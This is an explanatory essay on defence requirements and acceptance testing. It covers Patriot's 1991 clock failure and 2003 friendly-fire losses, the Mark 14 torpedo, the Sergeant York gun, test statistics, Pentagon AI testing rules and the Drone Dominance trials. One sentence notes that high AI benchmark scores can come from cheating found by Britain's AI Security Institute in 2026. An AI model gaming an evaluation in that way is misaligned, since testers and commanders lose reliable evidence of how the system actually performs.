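The Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, resembles the depot gun. Its radar detects objects in the sky, its computer classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile, and in automatic mode it fires at hostile ones unless an operator stops it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators published a good deal about these losses, including what the system's planners had expected it to face.

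### A clock for short stops

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Army originally meant Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. Crews would operate it for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army instead kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about 3,750 miles an hour. When a Scud approached Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, which was guarding the air base there, had been running for more than 100 hours.

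When a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes echoes only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. When an object appears inside the gate, the system confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile because it is outside the gate.

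The computer counted time in tenths of a second since its last restart. To make its prediction, it had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer, a 1970s design, could work to only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second that passed. With 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, the calculated time fell behind by 0.0034 seconds an hour, or about a third of a second after 100 hours.

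| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery's gate had shifted five times that far. The battery did not fire at the incoming Scud, which hit a barracks.

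The distances in the table are for a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. The fastest aircraft the Army had planned for flew at about a third of that speed, so after four hours of running at one site the gate would have been only nine metres out. A battery would have had to run for about 60 hours before the gate shifted by 137 metres, the error that was enough to lose track of a Scud. The rounding was a flaw in any use, but it was too small to matter in the planned use, and the software would have passed a test that copied that use. The software worked as built, but crews ran it for longer, and against faster targets, than the Army had planned.

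GAO describes Patriot's short stops at each site as an expectation and quotes no requirement that set a maximum running time. If the expectation was never written down, crews had no limit to follow and testers had no requirement to check. A written requirement that "the system shall track targets after 100 hours of continuous operation" would have given testers a reason to leave a Patriot running for four days.

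The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February.

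Officials at the Patriot Project Office did not use the data to work out when the system would fail, although a shift of 20% in eight hours implied a shift of 50%, enough to lose a target, after 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long that meant. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate close enough with little interruption. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

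With an accurate clock, Alpha Battery would have had a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher et al., 1999) reviews the long public dispute over how well Patriot performed in that war.

### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming directly at them. The battery sent a radio query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises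 the air force's Board of Inquiry, which found eight contributory factors.

One problem was how the software defined hostile missiles. Patriot recognised them by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

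A broad description helps protect the battery's crew from unfamiliar missiles, but friendly pilots bear the risk of a mistake. Patriot's developers could not know which country it would fight next, so a generic description was reasonable to start with. By March 2003 the Army did know, but the computer still held the generic criteria. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, suggests that earlier feedback from operators could have shown the developers that crews needed to adapt the criteria to local threats.

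The criteria also treated no reply from an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment as a sign of a missile, so Patriot's accuracy depended on a device inside another service's aircraft. IFF equipment on the ground sends a coded signal, and equipment in a friendly aircraft replies. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The lack of a reply could therefore mean a missile, an enemy aircraft, a broken device or a missing code.

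The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. The crew complied with the rules, but the Board concluded that they were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and attacked. Whoever wrote the self-defence rule was probably thinking of actual missiles, but in effect it let the crew fire at anything that matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and was labelled as one.

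Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board found that this crew had about a minute to decide, and that if it had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on how the system's developers dealt with human performance, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters for the remedy, because a crew with a minute has time to consult someone before firing.

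FlightGlobal describes the crew as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained. Both could be true. The Board criticised the training for concentrating on generic threats and neglecting the particular threats from Iraq and how to spot a false alarm.

The Board also listed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets by itself. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also criticised the return route, which took no account of where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

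American investigators gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the existing rules. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that several causes were to blame, including the wide criteria and the weak rules as well as the IFF. The Americans cleared the crew of negligence partly because it had followed the same rules that the British considered part of what had gone wrong.

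### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened next.

On 2 April a battalion's command post received a report of an incoming ballistic missile, which was actually a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

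By contrast, Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, makes the order sound like a decision to fire. It says that the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to launch status. NBC notes that the summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft as a missile. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the centre wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Ding attributes the false track to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft.

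In automatic mode, the Patriot system could start an engagement once it had a ready launcher and a hostile track. The commanders used standby, a control that served another purpose, to add a human check. If Hawley is right about the order, this precaution had a flaw they had not expected, because the launchers could not be made ready without removing the check. A requirement that the system wait for a separate order to fire would have let the director prepare the launchers and still decide whether to fire, as he thought he could.

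An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and based on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A mode borrowed from another system

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of human performance after the 2003 losses. He attributes much of the problem to training and misplaced trust, but he begins his account with an early design choice.

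An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Hawley considers near-complete automation reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft of several nations may be flying and mistakes are much more likely. The Army included the mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency, but at first told crews not to use it. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement.

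The Army then gave Patriot the job of intercepting ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews in the 1991 war switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and it later reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley says a senior member of the Army's inquiry later told him that his 1992 paper on the dangers of automating air defence had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

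The Army's own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training as "rote drills" and, Hawley reports, considered the system too deadly for crews with so little preparation. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not think better training would be enough, arguing that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in at the rare moment when it is wrong.

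The 2007 report also describes a requirement that nobody had properly specified. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem and assumed that operators would compensate for it, but nobody tested whether they could. In effect, the system depended on a rule such as "the crew shall catch the computer's mistakes" that did not state how many mistakes, how quickly or with what information.

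The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But it found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted mode of IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had ever resolved to fix it. The air-defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume. And Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but its crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

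As with the depot gun, harmless objects far outnumbered targets. Two wrongful attacks in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so Patriot would have met a requirement to attack no more than one friendly flight in 10,000. But those two attacks were 18% of the American Patriots' eleven engagements. Ding gives 25%, or three of twelve, because he also counts an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery.

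### How far back the causes go

Ding argues that the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, had created many of the crews' problems years earlier. They followed a waterfall process, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and soldiers try the system near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. He cites evidence that operational testing had revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. He also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much, because they had so little time and information when deciding whether to overrule the computer.

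That doubt is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die. Training could have helped only if it taught operators to tell a false alarm from a real attack, which would have been easier with better communications and the missing IFF codes.

Hawley and Ding agree more than their emphasis suggests. Hawley himself complains of an "irreversible waterfall" from requirements through testing to use, and Ding interviewed him and draws heavily on his work. They differ mainly over how much a better crew could have made up for a badly matched system.

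The Board's findings could support a more specific claim, that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were the root cause of the Tornado's loss. If the computer had not classified the aircraft as a missile, the Patriot crew would have had no grounds to fire in self-defence. That alone does not make the criteria the root cause, because a working IFF would also have prevented the attack, and a different route or a short delay might have. But the criteria are a stronger candidate than the broken IFF, because a broken device endangers one aircraft, while the criteria applied to every aircraft that descended towards a battery without answering. And since the encrypted mode often failed in exercises, somebody could have foreseen that some friendly aircraft would not answer.

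Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have made no difference in the case of the F/A-18, where the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

| Cause | Where it arose | Loss | Disagreement or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners expected short stops and slower targets | Requirement | Dhahran | GAO quotes no written limit on running time |
| The time conversion stopped at 24 binary digits | Design | Dhahran | The error hardly mattered in the planned use |
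| The warning gave no maximum running time | Use | Dhahran | Officials had the data to calculate one |
| The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide | Requirement or design | Tornado | The Board's summary does not say who chose them |
| The automatic mode came from Safeguard | Design | F/A-18 | The Army first advised against using the mode, so the later decision to rely on it also matters |
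| Tests revealed misclassification that developers did not fully fix | Test | Tornado | Developers relied on crews to catch the errors |
| Crews learned to trust the system | Training | Both aircraft | Ding doubts that more experience would have helped much |
| The rules allowed self-defence against whatever the computer called a missile | Use | Tornado | Central Command cited compliance with the rules; the British Board faulted the rules |
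| The battery lacked IFF codes and communications equipment | Use | Tornado | The Board thought the missing equipment might explain the missing codes |
| The aircraft's IFF failed without a cockpit warning | Design of the aircraft | Tornado | Central Command stressed this; the Board made it one factor of eight |
| "Ready" led straight to firing in automatic mode | Design and use | F/A-18 | The Army's board faulted the director; Hawley defended him |

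The entry about the worldwide criteria is the hardest to classify. If an approved document required the system to defend against every anti-radiation missile on the market, the contractor delivered what the Army ordered, and the requirement was at fault. If the document only specified "anti-radiation missiles", an engineer chose the broad reading, perhaps because missing a real missile would look worse in a test than flagging a friendly aircraft.

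### What changed afterwards

After the Gulf War, the Army ran an endurance test to make sure that long running times caused no other problems. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign. The restriction protected pilots, but as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

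The British officer who reviewed the Board's work recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure. The American panel wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, a repaired IFF, and more control for Patriot operators.

The Army tried to provide some of that control in a software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6. It tested the upgrade together with a new coordination centre, where a larger team could build a picture of the airspace before anyone fired. Hawley, who took part in the test, reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The test unit's training had gone badly, so it was hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the software. The request to release the upgrade took little account of these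 problems.

One reason was that the Army handled equipment faults and training faults differently. If a test found a fault in the equipment, including its software, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it by a deadline, and the Army's evaluator monitored progress. If a test found a fault in the crew's training, the evaluator could tell the responsible command but could not require a plan, so the fault could persist from one test to the next.

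By 2017 the Army was teaching operators that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Trainees also practised incidents like those of 2003, but the training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Crews still made the same sorts of mistakes when tests departed from the script.

The Army's review of the 2003 war also questioned the original assumptions about where Patriot would fight. According to the Arms Control Association, the review concluded that Patriot needed to become more mobile because American forces were now advancing instead of defending Europe. In 1991, by contrast, the batteries had stayed in one place for longer than the designers expected.

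Patriot's history has come up again in the debate over the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, argues that the command is not starting from scratch. The lesson it should take from Patriot depends on which causes of the system's failures it considers most important. If Hawley is right about expertise, the command could do a great deal by keeping operators in their jobs longer and training them on false alarms. The Tornado's loss suggests that the command would also need the power to change what a weapon's software counts as a target before each campaign. The services now approve their own requirements, so the command might have to persuade them to include that power in those requirements.

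## What do acceptance tests measure, and what do they miss?

Patriot's clock would have passed a test that ran the system only for the length of the short stops the Army had planned, because a test covers only the conditions its designers include. To turn a requirement into a test, engineers choose what to measure, the test conditions, the number of trials, and the passing result. For the depot gun, the requirement to "protect supply sites" became 95 detections in 100 flights by five types of drone.

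Once those 100 flights are in the contract, the contractor has good reason to treat them as the aim. Its payment depends on the 95 detections, so its engineers will collect pictures of the five types, preferably over ground like the test range, and put off the work on birds. This isn't cheating, but the detection rate now partly measures how well the engineers prepared for the test. If they had known nothing about it, the rate would have been a fair estimate of how the gun handles those drones. A measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

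### The torpedo that ran too deep

The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a submarine torpedo from its Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island. A magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where the blast would do the most damage, so the torpedo had to run at the right depth. It did in Newport's tests, but in the Pacific, captains watched torpedoes run straight at ships and pass underneath without exploding.

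*U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, the official history (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), describes how peacetime cost-cutting limited realistic testing. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Newport torpedo station wanted back every one it fired, so it used practice heads that were lighter than the live warhead and let the torpedo float at the end of its run. With a live warhead, the torpedo was heavier and ran deeper. The depth control also had a fault. It measured water pressure at a point where the flow past the hull lowered the pressure, so it steered the torpedo too deep. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that measured pressure in a similarly bad place, so the recorder was wrong by about as much as the depth control and their readings agreed.

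Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, arranged a cruder test in June 1942. His men hung a fishing net in a bay near Albany, filled a practice head with liquid until it weighed as much as a live warhead, and fired. The first torpedo, set for 10 feet, tore the net at 25. The Bureau of Ordnance objected to Lockwood's methods, so his crews repeated the trial, and in August Newport confirmed that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. The net measured depth only roughly, but it didn't rely on a pressure reading, so it wasn't subject to the error that made the torpedo run deep.

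Once the torpedoes ran at the correct depth, captains discovered that the magnetic exploder often went off too early. Before the war, the Navy had tested it with live warheads only in 1926, when one of two shots at an old submarine worked. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his captains to disconnect it and rely on the contact trigger, which fires when the torpedo hits something.

The contact exploder failed too. In July the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese ship with two hits at an awkward angle. The submarine's captain then took careful shots square into the ship's side, and eleven torpedoes failed to explode. The Navy fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane, and found that the firing pin tended to jam in a square hit, which was the shot captains had trained to take. A glancing blow was gentler and more often set off the warhead. Each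 fault had hidden the next, since a torpedo that passes under a ship doesn't test its firing pin. The Navy took about 21 months of war to find problems that a few dozen live shots in peacetime would probably have revealed.

### The gun that could not reach its targets

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted an armoured anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks. To save time, it asked for a vehicle made largely from existing parts. Ford Aerospace won the contract in 1981 with the Sergeant York, which had two 40-millimetre guns on an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from the one in the F-16 fighter.

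The guns were effective out to about 4 kilometres. That seemed enough when the Army wrote the requirement, because Soviet helicopters had to come about that close to fire their missiles at tanks. By the mid-1980s newer helicopters could fire from about 6 kilometres, so a gun that met its specification still could not have reached them. The radar also had trouble picking out helicopters that hovered low among trees.

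At the time, critics in Congress accused the Army of making the gun look better in the tests than it was. Some of the target drones carried reflectors that made them easier for the radar to find, and range officers blew up drones after the gun had fired at them. The Army's defenders answered that a small drone needs a reflector to look like a full-sized aircraft on radar, and that officers destroyed damaged drones for safety. The reflectors may well have been a fair way to correct for size, but a drone in open sky, with or without one, was a much easier target than a helicopter behind a wood.

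In the spring of 1985 the Army held mock battles to compare forces protected by the Sergeant York with forces protected by older weapons. John Krings, the Pentagon's first director of operational testing, reported that the gun was an improvement on the older Vulcan gun but did not protect troops adequately and was out of action too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August because he thought the improvement was too small to justify the cost, given the growing threat. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

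Krings's finding depends on the difference between a measure of performance and a measure of effectiveness. The gun performed better than the Vulcan, but the tanks it guarded were still not safe enough. No repair to the radar would have added 2 kilometres to the guns' range, though supporters could reasonably say that many of the gun's faults were fixable.

### How many trials it takes

If a system succeeds with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99% needs a test that a worse system would pass no more than one time in twenty. If the test allows no failures, 0.99ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which takes at least 299 trials. For 99.9% reliability, it takes at least 2,995.

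| Trials without a failure | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The depot gun's test plan has 20 flights by each type of drone. Even if the gun detected all 20 flights by one type, the army could claim only that it detects at least 86% of flights by that type.

Such a test can also reject a good system. A gun with a true detection rate of 99.5%, which is better than the buyer asked for, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. The buyer can allow one miss, but then needs 473 trials to make the same claim. At 20 flights a day, 2,995 flights would take 150 days, and if the contractor changes the recognition software on day 140, the earlier flights will have tested software the gun no longer uses.

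All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. Thirty flights in one afternoon share the same light, wind and background, so if the gun succeeds on the first flight, it will probably succeed on the rest. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 30 flights a day for ten days and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 9.7, so the 300 flights count as about 31 independent ones. A perfect score would then show roughly 91% reliability instead of 99%.

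### Conditions that nobody sampled

More flights do not help if they leave out the conditions that matter. Tate and Sparrow (2018) write in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that engineers can test a few chosen conditions and estimate the rest, as they do for car tyres, if four assumptions hold. Engineers must know which factors are important, there must not be too many of them, performance must change smoothly between the tested points, and engineers must know in advance where it might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow expect at least some of these assumptions to fail for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could easily run to billions or trillions.

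A requirement that a machine must never do something is even harder to test. Tate and Sparrow point out that a marksman can prove he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it, but no demonstration can prove that he will never shoot a civilian. Armies instead rely on selection and training to control where soldiers point their rifles, while a rifle's safety certificate covers whether it might explode in the user's face. In the depot gun, software controls where the weapon points, so the buyer needs evidence that catastrophic mistakes nobody has thought of are extremely rare.

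An older Air Force example shows how badly a target-recognition program can do when conditions change. In December 2021, Patrick Tucker reported in *Defense One* on an experimental program that Major General Daniel Simpson had described. It had been trained on images of a single missile, taken by one sensor at an angle. On images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. It still reported about 90% confidence, so an operator who relied on that figure would have had no warning of the errors.

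Image recognition has improved much since then, and newer models' confidence is often a better guide to their accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest designs of that time matched their confidence to their accuracy better than older ones did, and lost less of this ability in unfamiliar conditions. A buyer still has to check this match in the conditions where the weapon will be used. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises Pentagon testers to keep revising their metrics, because a model's technical scores may not reflect how the system performs in operations. A high score may also come from cheating of the kind that Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026.

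### What the Pentagon now tells testers to do

Operational testers at the Department of Defense have had specific rules for AI since *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set, adjust it with the second, and share the third with the testers so that both can measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth set private. It must contain no examples from the other three and include both familiar and new kinds of examples.

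Keeping the test pictures secret makes it harder for a contractor to prepare for the test, and it might have caught the Air Force recogniser's weakness. It helps less when the testers make the same mistake as the developers, as at Newport, where the recorder had the same error as the torpedo. If both sides use instructions that count a child's toy as a drone, the secret pictures will be labelled the same way as the training pictures, and the test will score a gun as correct for identifying every toy as a drone. The testers would need someone else to write their labelling instructions, preferably someone who has been to the village.

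The manual also calls for testers to measure how often a system does things nobody intended, and whether its users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Nobody had tested that ability in Patriot's crews before 2003. Testers need the developer's data and models to do any of this, so they are supposed to help write the contract that gives them access.

But the manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover a program that learned to dogfight in a simulator or a language model that plans strikes. The general duty to test still applies to both, but the testers have to work out the method themselves.

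The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends several ways for developmental testing to judge behaviour that a list of separate requirements would miss. One is to hold the machine to the standards that a trained human operator must meet in the same task. For the depot gun, the army could use the standard for guards who shoot at drones, but it would not find one for holding fire on toys, because armies have seldom needed to grade guards on that. The guidebook says that suitable human standards may not exist and that experts may have to interpret those that are harder to measure.

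Task-based certification approves a machine for one job at a time, much as a trainee qualifies. The army might certify the gun for fast drones over open ground in daylight, and withhold approval for night work or for sites near houses until it had better evidence. The army could then use the gun without first testing it in every situation, which would be impossible. This works only if commanders respect the limits, and a commander facing a drone attack at night may well switch on a gun certified only for daylight.

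The third method, mission-based testing, puts the system into a realistic operation with other forces and a full range of threats. It is the closest of the three to the mock battles that revealed the Sergeant York's flaws. The guidebook warns that such tests are expensive and slow to organise, and that testers may not be able to represent every threat. It also suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough, but most of the models used for this assume that the environment stays the same. A gun that improved steadily at a desert range could lose much of that improvement when moved to an estuary with many gulls.

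### The office that checks the testers

Krings's office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on the results. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created the test office in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's early test failures.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified them by citing an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, ended contractor support within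 seven days, and projected savings of $300 million a year.

The office later regained some posts and had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its land warfare team, which would probably oversee a depot gun, went from 19 posts to 4, then back to 5. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The office dropped some because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

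The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. Military Times reported that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes were on the oversight list in February 2026, so a depot gun bought through that route might get no oversight from the office.

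This is evidence of a risk. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the missing staff would have found, though few such cases could have come to light within a year. Hegseth defended accepting the risk in a November 2025 speech, quoted by Military Times, saying "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers who have no defence against drones are in danger while testers finish their work. But a fault that gets past the testers turns acquisition risk into operational risk, because troops then discover it in battle, as the Mark 14's captains did.

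The tests have also become harder for outsiders to follow. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon said was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, found the files still on the same website in mid-August and posted its own copies. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter in which Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports and explain the cuts. The law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, so the Pentagon's security argument would have to involve more than classified details.

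### Buying the drones that win

While cutting the test office, the Pentagon also began buying small attack drones through public competitions. Under the Drone Dominance Program, it plans to buy more than 200,000 by 2027 after a series of trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the vendors' drones. Twenty-five vendors competed in the first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, and 11 won orders (DroneXL, 2026). Those orders covered about 30,000 drones, for roughly $150 million.

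Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes one mission in which operators flew a drone 10 kilometres to a net. In another, they flew by day and by night among buildings and had to hit a target one room inside. In an optional test with live warheads, some vendors' own pilots flew for bonus points.

After their flights, operators judged how usable each drone was and whether they would take it into battle. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* says separate evaluators scored strike accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. DroneXL, however, says military operators did all the scoring. It puts the number of operators at roughly 100, while Autonomy Global puts it at roughly 60.

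DroneXL adds that the programme published its scoring method along with the leaderboard, which is useful because the weights can decide the winner. For example, one drone might score 90 for accuracy and 60 for usability, and another 75 and 80. If accuracy counts for 60% of the total, the first drone wins by 78 points to 77. If the two count equally, it loses by 75 to 77.5. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much accuracy the Pentagon will give up for a drone that is easier to fly, much as a requirements officer would have done under the old system.

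The trials have advantages over requirements documents. Soldiers judge a machine they have just flown, and a vendor can't win with a promise. Tall pines at Fort Benning interfered with radio signals, which created a valuable test that the organisers had not planned and nobody had needed to write into a requirement. Officials also responded to problems faster than they might have through a formal requirements process. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports that by April they had promised quicker feedback for vendors and more training for operators.

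Operators at the first Gauntlet had only two hours to get to know each drone. Officials acknowledged that a powerful drone that was hard to fly could score worse than a weaker one that was easy to fly (DefenseScoop, 2026). For the second Gauntlet, the programme gave operators four days and added continuous jamming. These changes should favour more sophisticated drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. Two hours is a sensible limit if the army means to hand drones to any infantryman, and four days makes more sense for a trained crew.

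The small number of flights is a more serious weakness. Each team at the first Gauntlet used ten drones before the urban missions began. If one drone has a true hit rate of 80% and another 70%, the worse one will do at least as well over ten flights about 40% of the time. Scores from several missions and opinions from many operators reduce the role of luck, but a small gap on the leaderboard means little. According to UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*, officials stressed that the ranking showed how drones had done in particular scenarios and did not necessarily identify the best ones overall.

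Winning the Gauntlet is also weak evidence about the drones a vendor later delivers. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that shortages delayed deliveries from the first round. If a vendor responded to a shortage by fitting a different camera or radio, soldiers would receive a drone that nobody had tested in the Gauntlet.

None of the measures reported from the first trial counts strikes on the wrong object. That was defensible while a soldier flew each drone and chose its target. But *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the programme wanted more sophisticated autonomy from the second Gauntlet, after which the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) names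 the two companies with the highest scores. A vendor that wants to join them has a strong reason to make its software find targets faster, but little reason to make it hold back when the target might be a farmer's van. The organisers could park a few such vans on the course and subtract points for each one hit, but they would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

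## How do law and ethics get into a requirement?

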